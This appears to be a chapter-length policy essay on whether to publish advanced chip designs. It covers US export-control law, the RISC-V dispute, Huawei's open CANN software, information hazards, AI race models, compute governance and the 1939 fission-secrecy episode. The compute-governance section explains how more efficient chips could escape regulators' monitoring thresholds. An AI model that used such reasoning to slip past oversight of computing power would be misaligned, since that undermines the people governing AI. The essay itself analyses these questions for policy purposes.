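A government cares about who gains from a release as well as how much. If an American start-up publishes a circuit and another American firm copies it, the start-up loses part of its lead, but the United States keeps its own. If a Chinese firm copies it, the United States loses part of its lead too.

Suppose American firms need 36 months to develop a new chip and Chinese firms need 60. A published design saves the Americans 6 months and the Chinese 12. Both countries get the chip sooner, but the American lead falls from 24 months to 18. Whether an official welcomes the release depends on whether they care more about getting better chips or preserving the lead. American export law mostly lets the developer decide whether to publish.

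### What American law treats as published

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods, software and technical information, except those that other agencies control, such as weapons. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

Published information falls outside these regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, counts unclassified technology or software as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. It can be released on a public website, in a library, or at a conference open to anyone interested. Authors may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers if they intend to make it public upon acceptance.

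The two exceptions are encryption software, which has to meet extra conditions, and files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, which remain under control even when anyone can download them. The firearm rule shows that officials can single out one kind of published design file, but they have not done so for chips.

A separate exclusion covers fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A company can do such research and may briefly delay publication to protect patent rights. But once it decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the regulations.

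Suppose a start-up in California has drawn the layout of an advanced AI chip. While the file is private, the start-up would probably need a licence to email it to an engineer in Shanghai. If it posts the file on a public website and lets anyone share it, the engineer can download it legally. But this exclusion for published material covers only information and software, so shipping her the finished chip may still require a licence.

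The start-up might prefer to show the file to a few foreign researchers under a confidentiality agreement, but this is more likely to require an export licence than publishing the file, because the file stays unpublished. A file probably also counts as unpublished if its terms let everyone read it but forbid them to redistribute it. The law therefore gives firms with foreign partners a reason to publish, though few would give up a valuable trade secret to avoid applying for a licence.

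### Sharing a design without leaving the country

Sharing controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, this can happen through a conversation or by letting someone inspect equipment that reveals the technology.

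The start-up may therefore need a licence to show its unpublished layout to a Chinese engineer who works in the same office on a temporary visa. It would not need one if she had a green card, because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts citizens, permanent residents and some people with protected status. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the rule for everyone else depends on their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

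These rules make it harder to hire people for secret work. A start-up can discuss its published theory with any applicant, but may have to wait for a licence before a foreign recruit can work on its unpublished circuits. The delay matters most in a new field, where few people of any nationality have the right skills. Public funding, such as the federal money proposed for Extropic, can further restrict who may see the work.

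### Quantum computers, chip factories and secret patents

In September 2024 the Commerce Department added quantum computers to its export control list. Whether a machine is controlled depends on how many qubits (its basic units of information) it has and how reliable they are. A machine with 34 qubits is controlled only if its basic two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, while one with 2,000 qubits is controlled regardless of its error rate. The same rule covers some of the refrigeration and electronics that quantum computers need, as well as know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest generation of chips.

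American quantum laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so requiring a licence for each would have been a heavy burden. The department generally allowed the laboratories to share quantum technology with foreign staff in the United States, but required reports on sharing with nationals of certain countries, including China. Countries that adopted equivalent controls also got easier access to the listed items. The exclusions for published work still applied, so physicists could publish methods for reducing errors in quantum machines even if they could not ship the machines to China.

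Inventors who apply for a patent face a stricter law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. It can renew the order every year for as long as the agency asks. Violating the order can lead to prison, though inventors who comply can claim compensation.

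About 6,000 of these secrecy orders are in force, but the wartime orders that Gross studied are better evidence of how secrecy affects innovation. Published patents are free of export control, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A developer that files a patent application and publishes the next day will usually have published before the defence agencies finish reading the application, so the orders mainly restrain inventors who file and wait.

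The main changes of 2026 concern chips and access to them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. In November, BIS extended its controls to computing power used remotely. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries.

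The November rule also withdrew a control that the government had announced in January 2025 but never enforced, on the weights of the most advanced AI models. The control exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send an unpublished model's weights to many countries, but not to publish the weights of an equally capable model.

Another part of the November rule requires foundries to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips made for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going. Engineers who download a published design for such a chip can study and change it, but they may have trouble finding anyone allowed to make it for them.

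### How RISC-V became a political issue

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on RISC-V in 2010 because they wanted an instruction set that anyone could use and extend. The leading alternatives belonged to companies. AMD, for example, licenses its instruction set from Intel, and Apple licenses from Arm, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. RISC-V is free and no owner can refuse permission to use it, which appeals to Chinese designers who want to depend less on foreign technology.

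The foundation that manages the RISC-V standard moved from Delaware to Switzerland in March 2020 (Judy, 2026, *Washington’s chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*). The United States had not restricted the standard, but some of the foundation's members feared that it would.

American lawmakers began pressing for restrictions in 2023. Senator Marco Rubio said that China was developing open chip architecture to "dodge our sanctions", according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted every American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, TechCentral reported.

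In November 2023, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the commerce secretary about RISC-V (House Select Committee on China, 2023). They cited a report that China had accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and said that Biren, a Chinese AI chip company under American export restrictions, was reportedly working with RISC-V. The members accepted that open collaboration could benefit the American chip industry, but wanted to limit it to the United States and its allies.

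One industry executive replied that the licence requirement would be like "banning us from working on the internet". *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that RISC-V contains no sensitive intellectual property and that companies can help develop it without revealing any of their own.

The House members compared their proposal with existing licence requirements for other chip architectures. The government can control an unpublished processor design because its owner has kept it private, but anyone can already download the RISC-V specification. A licence requirement could stop Americans from helping Chinese engineers with future versions, but it could not take away the current one.

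Congress could instead abolish the exclusion for published technology. *Understanding "RISC-y Business"* (2023) explains that this is unlikely because the software industry relies on the exclusion and would fight to keep it. RISC-V is a much easier target because it is the only open hardware project that lawmakers regularly discuss as a security risk.

Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating the risks of Chinese access to RISC-V in April 2024. The investigation apparently led to no controls on the standard. In August 2026, cnyes' *中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰！美國擬封殺RISC-V、開源晶片架構恐納出口管制* reported that a retired American colonel was still urging the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to put RISC-V under export control.

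Some critics have narrowed their demands. In 2023 Senator Mark Warner said export law needed "a dramatic paradigm shift" to deal with open-source technology. By September 2025 he wanted BIS to keep most open-source technology outside the regulations, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025). He now objected mainly to organisations in which companies pay for membership and develop standards together. At RISC-V International, Chinese companies held nearly half the board seats. Those with governance roles included Huawei and Phytium, to which American firms generally cannot export without a licence.

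Warner asked BIS to use its power over deemed exports against such organisations. That power could cover private technical advice, which the exclusion for published information doesn't protect. But the regulations also exclude information released for certain standards work, so BIS would probably have to narrow that exclusion first.

Judy, a state legislator in Indiana, proposes a different compromise. He would require licences for powerful finished RISC-V chips and bar restricted companies from leading the organisation, but let American engineers keep taking part. He argues that ordering them out would speed up China's progress.

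### Who gains if Americans stay away?

China's government regards RISC-V as a way to become less vulnerable. A vice minister of industry called it a key path to self-reliance in November 2025, according to SESEC's *RISC-V Conference Highlights China’s Push for Global Open-Source Chip Leadership*. iTnews Asia's *China bets on open-source RISC-V standard for chip design* reports that a research academy of the Chinese army has used the standard in a patented chip design. Some Chinese graphics chip makers told cnyes that they use RISC-V almost exclusively in new designs because a political dispute could interrupt their Arm licences.

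These examples support the lawmakers' central claim that an open standard helps a rival escape controls. A government can press Arm or Intel to stop licensing to a Chinese company, but nobody issues licences for RISC-V. But the benefit to China is limited. Che (2022) notes in *Tech war* that Chinese designers using RISC-V still depended heavily on American design software. They also need a factory, and American controls restrict China's access to the most advanced manufacturing equipment. The main AI chips also typically use instruction sets that their makers developed themselves, so China could build them without RISC-V.

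Chinese companies are nevertheless using the standard in more demanding products. *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes SpacemiT's 46-core server processor and Lanxin's 48-core one, which has additional AI circuits. The open instruction set carries no licence fee, but an industry professional interviewed for the article warned that customers might refuse to switch if adapting their software cost too much.

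Claims about RISC-V's overall success need some caution. Ni Guangnan, a prominent Chinese computer engineer, has put its share of the world processor market at 25%, according to UDN's *中美科技戰下....雙方在RISC-V領域展開前所未有力度合作* (2026). Judy cites RISC-V International's figure of almost 2.5 billion cores a year. Arm's customers ship nearly 30 billion chips a year, many with several cores, so Ni's estimate seems far too high. He may have been counting only certain products.

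One argument against restrictions is that they harm the country that imposes them. In *Reclaiming the Future*, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) argue that science advances fastest when researchers can collaborate easily, and that limiting their contacts inevitably slows it down. They accept that some countries exploit American openness, but warn that universities may abandon whole areas of research if compliance becomes too expensive. They add that the United States depends on attracting talented foreigners.

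Aiken and colleagues want Congress to reaffirm NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive. Under the directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if the government wants to control the results of federally funded university research, it should classify them, as it does with nuclear weapons work. Aiken and colleagues oppose an intermediate category of "sensitive but not classified" information, which would leave researchers less sure what they could share.

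The paper presents computing researchers' views of their own field, and it asserts that restrictions do harm without measuring how much. It also deals mainly with government-funded research, whereas companies now do much of the work on RISC-V. The history of RISC-V is better evidence that restrictions can drive shared work abroad, since the foundation moved to Switzerland over the mere prospect of them. The American engineers did not move with it, however, and the House members complained that much of the work still relied on those engineers.

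China and the United States still have almost equal numbers of members in RISC-V International, 89 and 87 by UDN's count, but Chinese members make up 50% of the top tier and American members 38%. MIPS, an American processor designer owned by GlobalFoundries, said in September 2026 that it was working closely with Chinese companies on the standard. If the American members left, the Chinese members would still have the published specification and would hold a larger share of the votes.

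A restriction preserves the American lead only if it delays Chinese firms by more than it delays American ones. In the example at the start of this section, the lead after publication was 18 months. If a ban on collaboration delayed Chinese firms by two months and American firms by four, the lead would fall to 16 months. If those delays were reversed, it would rise to 20. The second result is more plausible when Americans have important unpublished knowledge, which is usually about circuits and manufacturing rather than an instruction set.

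### Huawei opens its answer to CUDA

In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would release CANN, the software for its Ascend AI chips, as open source, according to Newsgd's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem*. CANN translates programs written in common AI frameworks into operations the chips can perform, much as CUDA does for Nvidia's chips.

The following month Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, spoke frankly about developers' difficulties with Ascend (The Digital Insider, *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025*, 2025). Huawei promised to publish the software by the end of the year, but the initial plan was less open than the announcement suggested. According to Tech-Now's *Huawei’s Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), Huawei would open only the interfaces of its compiler and virtual instruction set, which turn a program into instructions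 for the chip, and the release would cover only existing chips.

Huawei came close to its deadline. The *CHANGELOG*, a release log for one part of CANN, describes version 8.5.0, dated 23 January 2026, as fully open source for two existing generations of Ascend systems. In March, Huawei (2026) said that all of CANN's software components were openly available, from its libraries of basic operations to its programming languages.

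In August 2026 Huawei also open-sourced AscendNPU IR, the internal language on which the compiler is based, and a version of Triton for Ascend chips (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*, 2026). Programmers who already use Triton on Nvidia or AMD chips have less to learn before trying Huawei's hardware.

These releases cover software, not the circuit designs of the Ascend chips or the methods for manufacturing them. The software is strictly open source only if its licence lets a competitor such as Cambricon, another Chinese maker of AI chips, adapt the code for its own hardware.

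Huawei has opened the layer in which Nvidia has its strongest hold on customers. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei's chips to remain behind Nvidia's through this decade, partly because Huawei can't use the densest manufacturing processes. Henkel and colleagues found that openness particularly suited component makers behind the leading edge, and Huawei is in much the same position.

It is less clear whether outside developers have joined. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reports that Huawei claimed 4 million developers and more than 3,000 software partners in February 2026. The developer count may include people who registered but never wrote anything for the chips. Huawei also offers internships and rewards for completing tasks on the compiler, which suggests it did not expect volunteers to do all the work it wanted.

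Outside researchers have begun to use CANN's public code. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) turns real CANN repositories into more than 400 programming tasks for testing AI coding systems, and notes that such tests had focused on CUDA and AMD's ROCm. This use doesn't show that anyone is improving the software or buying chips because of it.

Even a large increase in outside contributions would be hard to attribute to openness. American export controls limit the supply of Nvidia's best chips to China, so many Chinese developers would have had to learn Huawei's software even if it had remained closed. If developers who can easily buy Nvidia chips still chose Ascend, that would be much stronger evidence that opening CANN had worked.

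## When is it dangerous to publish a powerful idea?

Export controls depend largely on which country would receive an item, but some ideas may be dangerous to publish whoever receives them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term information hazard for a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

The safety case for withholding an idea has four premises: publication can't be undone, it helps attackers more than defenders, it speeds up a race whose competitors are already tempted to cut corners, and one careless group can publish what everyone else has held back. A further argument for withholding ideas about computing hardware is that a much better chip could make AI harder to govern.

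### A published idea stays published

Publishing a circuit can't be undone, so waiting is valuable if the developer might learn something in the meantime. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of bringing $10 million in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $50 million in damage. Publishing now is worth $9 million − $5 million, or $4 million, on average. A year's study would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $8 million. The developer would then publish only if the release was safe, for an average gain of 0.9 × $8 million, or $7.2 million. Waiting a year without the study would bring an average gain of 0.9 × $8 million − $5 million, or $2.2 million, which is less than the gain from publishing now.

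OpenAI tried partial release in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the students wanted to show that partial publication was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same.

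A developer can delay publication only as long as the idea stays secret, which may not be long for a theory. But governments and foundries can still block a chip's manufacture after its design has spread, although this becomes harder if many factories can make it.

### Who can use the idea, and who can defend against it?

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for deciding whether a publication would increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publishing does little extra harm. They then ask whether attackers could understand the publication and use it, which may require money, equipment or further knowledge.

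Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups would misuse a technique if they could. Five could discover it themselves, and 30, including those five, could use it after reading a paper, so the paper adds 25 potential attackers. If the developer also releases code that 60 of the groups could run, the code adds another 30.

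The framework also covers whether defenders would have known of the danger anyway, how many people would work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and what it would cost to put in place everywhere. These factors favor disclosing software flaws, because a programmer can often fix one within weeks and users' computers then install the fix automatically.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders much less when the flaw is in a physical lock. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of replacing the whole system, which would have to happen one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowledge of nuclear engineering favors attackers even more, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

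Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. People can use AI to exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which can't be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe reason carefully, but their framework doesn't assign weights to its factors, so two people could apply it to the same paper and disagree. It also leaves out economic and scientific benefits, which could justify publishing research even if it makes misuse somewhat worse.

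Under this framework, publishing the theory of a new chip seems fairly safe. A criminal who reads about noisy transistors still needs a design team, a foundry and software before he can harm anyone. The Goldilocks zone is mainly chip companies and governments that have engineers and access to factories but lack the idea. Regulators also learn from the publication that a new kind of machine may be coming. The premise that publishing helps attackers more than defenders is much stronger when the release is close to being an attack itself, such as working instructions for breaking a widely used code.

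But Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude what they call structural risks, such as military instability caused by a technology's spread. Most of the harm from a better chip would probably be structural, because the chip would change which companies or states can build powerful AI and how quickly.

### Publishing into a race

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expects the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because more people can use existing techniques and the economic benefits spread widely. He is more worried about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. A developer with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If publication had cut its lead to three months, it would lose the race by running the same tests.

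Bostrom assesses each kind of openness separately. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make the race closer, whereas sharing safety methods and a developer's goals is probably beneficial. He favours a partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. His overall verdict depends partly on whose interests count, because people alive today may gain a good deal if advanced AI arrives sooner, but its safety matters far more to future generations than its timing.

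*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about speed. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds AI first. The winner's s is also the chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of a safe result.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

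Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can just overtake it by taking precautions of s − Δ, which gives the follower an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when

s = Δ / e

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower will cut its own and overtake. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can take full precautions. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader can take precautions of only 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader then publishes work that halves its lead, the chance of disaster rises to 85%.

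Wider participation makes the race more dangerous, at least when the newcomers become serious competitors, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in skill. If skills are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team leads the runner-up by an average of one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. With complete enmity, the average chance of a safe result therefore falls from 33% to 17%.

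The model's least intuitive result concerns information. According to *Racing to the precipice*, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Solving the model for two teams gives these average chances of a safe result:

| Range of skills and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from 0 to 1, complete enmity | 50% | 33% | 33% |
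| Skills from 0 to 2, complete enmity | 100% | 67% | 58% |
| Skills from 0 to 1, half enmity | 100% | 44% | 58% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. But research teams usually have some idea of their own ability, so a developer that announces its progress mainly moves the race from the third column to the last. That change makes no difference in the first row, raises the danger in the second, and lowers it in the third, because a team that can see it is well ahead can be more careful. In this model, then, knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, but it doesn't always.

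Openness might also reduce enmity, since a team that loses can still use whatever the winner publishes. In the formula, halving both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's precautions unchanged, so a release makes this race more dangerous only if it shrinks the lead by a larger factor than it shrinks the enmity. Nobody has measured either effect for a new kind of chip.

The Effective Altruism Forum's article *AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team to succeed gains disproportionately and teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions. Chip development fits the first condition much better than the second, because a chip company has few precautions that could cause a catastrophe if skipped. The AI companies that would buy the chip are the competitors that might skip such precautions. If all of them can buy it, their relative positions may hardly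 change, but everyone would have less time for safety research.

### Twenty groups, each with a small chance of error

Suppose 20 groups independently find a design that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each group considers the matter honestly but has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one group publishes.

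Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise without malice, because when each group can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits effectively decides for everyone. The paper recommends that groups give some weight to what the others would decide, for example by deliberating together or following a majority. In the example, requiring three of the 20 groups to favour publication independently would cut the chance of a wrong release from 64% to about 8%.

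A rule that lets any one group block a release creates the opposite risk, that a beneficial design will be withheld. If each of the 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to such a design, there is a 64% chance that at least one will veto it. The curse is therefore an argument for consulting others before acting, rather than for secrecy in general.

The 64% also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Researchers in the same field read the same papers and often share the same blind spots. If all 20 groups always erred together, the chance of a wrong release would be only 5%, and in real fields it lies somewhere between 5% and 64%. The chance is also much lower with fewer groups, at 14% for three independent ones.

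Developers sometimes reply that restraint is pointless because someone else will publish anyway. In the example, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 groups publishes, so one group's restraint cuts the chance of release from 100% to 62%, which is well worth having. But if each of the others had a 20% chance of publishing, the chance of release would still be almost 99%, and one group's restraint would achieve very little. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this reply aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a conference or funding agency that can set rules, but a start-up whose rivals have agreed to nothing has more reason to consider what those rivals are likely to do.

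Dozens of groups may understand the theory behind a new chip, while only one or two have a working layout and a factory that can produce it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest for theory, which does the least harm on its own. A company that keeps its layouts secret doesn't have to worry about dozens of other groups releasing the same files.

### Chips that regulators can find and count

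Several proposals for governing AI rely on controlling the computers that train it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large AI models need thousands of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Governments can count the chips and prevent people from buying them, which is impossible with an algorithm that anyone can copy. Very few companies supply the most advanced chips, and they depend on even fewer makers of manufacturing equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

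With this leverage, governments could require companies to report large training runs, direct computing power towards beneficial projects, or deny it to developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such policies weaken as better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing power.

A far more efficient chip that older factories could make might weaken these controls faster. Suppose inspectors look for data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts. If the new chip did the same work with a hundredth of the electricity, an equally capable data centre would need only 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes use on average. Many more companies, including several in China, could make such a chip than can make the best conventional ones. Regulators would have to monitor more suppliers and find smaller data centres.

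Existing rules may also measure the wrong thing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are ordinary arithmetic steps. A thermodynamic chip updates random bits instead, so a regulator would have to decide how many operations each update counts as.

By a rough conversion, it would take between a dozen and more than 100 of Extropic's Z1 chips to match one Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022. Each of Z1's 269,568 pbits has 16 neighbours, and an ordinary computer would need a multiplication and an addition for each neighbour, or 32 operations per update. If every pbit updates between 1 million and 10 million times a second, as Amico and colleagues expect, Z1 does the equivalent of 9 to 86 trillion operations a second. The H100 is rated at roughly 1,000 trillion. If the higher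 sampling rate Extropic advertises refers to the whole chip, two or three Z1s would be enough. Even these estimates may overstate Z1's performance, since its updates are useful only for programs that suit its sparse wiring.

Research on governing AI through hardware has barely dealt with quantum, optical or neuromorphic chips. Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, such as keeping memory and computation in the same place and working only when a signal arrives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies technical ways to verify that chip owners comply with regulations or treaties, but it concentrates on hardware for large neural networks and does not systematically cover these other chips.

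*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that current frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, are poorly suited to neuromorphic systems. The frameworks assume that a developer trains a model centrally and that the model then stays the same, but a neuromorphic system can adapt as it operates. An inspector who approves such a system in January may find that it behaves differently in June. This problem is separate from the difficulty of counting chips, though the same chip could present both.

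None of the new chips is close to undermining efforts to govern AI by controlling computing power. Outsiders can't use Z1 until 2027, and Extropic's claims of greater efficiency still rest on estimates. Intel made the 1,152 processors in Hala Point, a neuromorphic research system announced in 2024, with one of its newest processes, so they still depend on advanced factories. Nobody has trained a leading AI model on Z1, Hala Point or Normal Computing's CN101.

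The position would change if an independent laboratory measured a large energy saving on a commercially useful model and several older factories could then make the chip in quantity. A saving in training would matter more than one in running finished models, because regulators' thresholds mostly concern training. The chip would also need good software, and software is the layer Extropic has opened most fully.

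A new chip is easier to govern than a GPU as long as only one company sells it. The company knows how many it has made and who bought them, and officials have only one supplier to regulate. Publishing the theory would weaken this control slowly, as rivals develop their own versions. Publishing complete layouts for an ordinary factory process could end it much sooner. The parts of the design that firms keep secret for profit are therefore also the ones regulators have most reason to want kept secret.

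### Verdon, Buterin and the danger of closed technology

The main argument against secrecy is that it concentrates power. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that this fear is also common among people who worry about AI safety. In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin explained how a hardware breakthrough could concentrate power. If all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. But if one developer finds a sudden leap, such as a way to get 100 times more computing power, it can use that advantage to find further improvements before anyone else.

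Suppose one company has twice its rival's computing power and secretly discovers a method that makes that power 100 times as effective. Its advantage grows from 2:1 to 200:1. If it publishes the method and both companies can use it, the ratio returns to 2:1. A safety policy that keeps the method secret could therefore create the danger it was meant to prevent, unless somebody can also control what the company does with its lead.

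Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that people should advance technology as fast as possible. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he debated Buterin in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode that the venture capital firm a16z crypto released on 25 March and a16z reran on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The discussion lasted more than an hour and a half, including about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, according to a16z crypto's episode notes.

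*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of the exchange, reports Verdon's argument that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Slowing down would let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. In a world with many capable rivals, none can impose its will on the rest, because the others can match its technology or respond to its attacks. Secrecy also requires someone to decide who may have the technology, and whoever decides has a lot of power.

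Shevlane and Dafoe note that the proliferation of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because an attacker becomes vulnerable to retaliation. Openness can also let outsiders expose errors that a closed laboratory might miss, as outside physicists did with the Delft group's claim about an exotic particle.

But rivals can restrain one another only if they can see an attack coming, identify the attacker and respond in time. Deterrence does little to prevent accidents, and it may not stop someone who doesn't expect to be caught. The unilateralist's curse is also a problem for Verdon's position, because every additional group with a dangerous capability is another group that might misjudge it. His argument is more convincing when the greatest threat is one dominant company or state than when a small group could cause a disaster on its own.

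Open theory also won't spread power very far if only a few companies can afford the hardware. According to the account of the debate, training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of GPUs and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheap chip that ordinary factories could make would let many more competitors take part. Verdon's argument therefore depends on such a chip, but the same properties would make it difficult to govern AI by controlling computing power. Anyone who wants both widely distributed AI and strict control of chips will have to give up some of one or the other.

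Extropic hasn't released enough to satisfy this argument, because rivals can't limit a company's power with a simulator if they have no comparable machine to run their programs on. But keeping the circuits secret is an ordinary commercial choice, and Extropic may need the revenue to build the chip.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He also fears concentrated power, and according to the account of the debate, he compared control of the most advanced AI by a single actor to a nuclear monopoly. But he wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as encryption, rather than everything. In a February 2026 post, he favoured "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). He also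 acknowledged that open AI models can invite attacks. By November, he supported slowing the race to build AI data centres, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

D/acc is easier to apply to encryption than to a general-purpose chip, which speeds up an attacker's programs as well as a hospital's. Bostrom makes a similar point about basic AI research, whose methods have so many uses that developers can rarely speed up only the good uses.

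A chip developer can still favour defence by choosing which layers to publish. It could publish tested measurements of speed and power consumption, which regulators need to count the chips, and features that let an inspector verify what a chip is doing. It could withhold the layouts that would let any factory make copies. Extropic, for example, could publish measurements for Z1 without releasing its circuits, and customers would want those measurements as much as regulators do.

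## What happened when nuclear scientists chose what to publish?

Between 1939 and 1958, nuclear scientists and their governments tried most of the options available to a chip developer today. They published freely, agreed not to publish, released the theory while withholding the engineering, and then opened a whole field of reactor research. Many of their letters and official papers are now public, so historians can compare what people expected from each choice with what happened.

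### A telegram to Paris

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If fission also released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether nuclear fission releases neutrons. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to withhold their results. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

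Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had independently found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes the plan that Szilard's circle then cabled to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would show who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support the plan, although Bohr doubted that it would work.

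Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington work was harmless and that the laboratory had promised to cooperate. Joliot decided to publish anyway. His group's next paper estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

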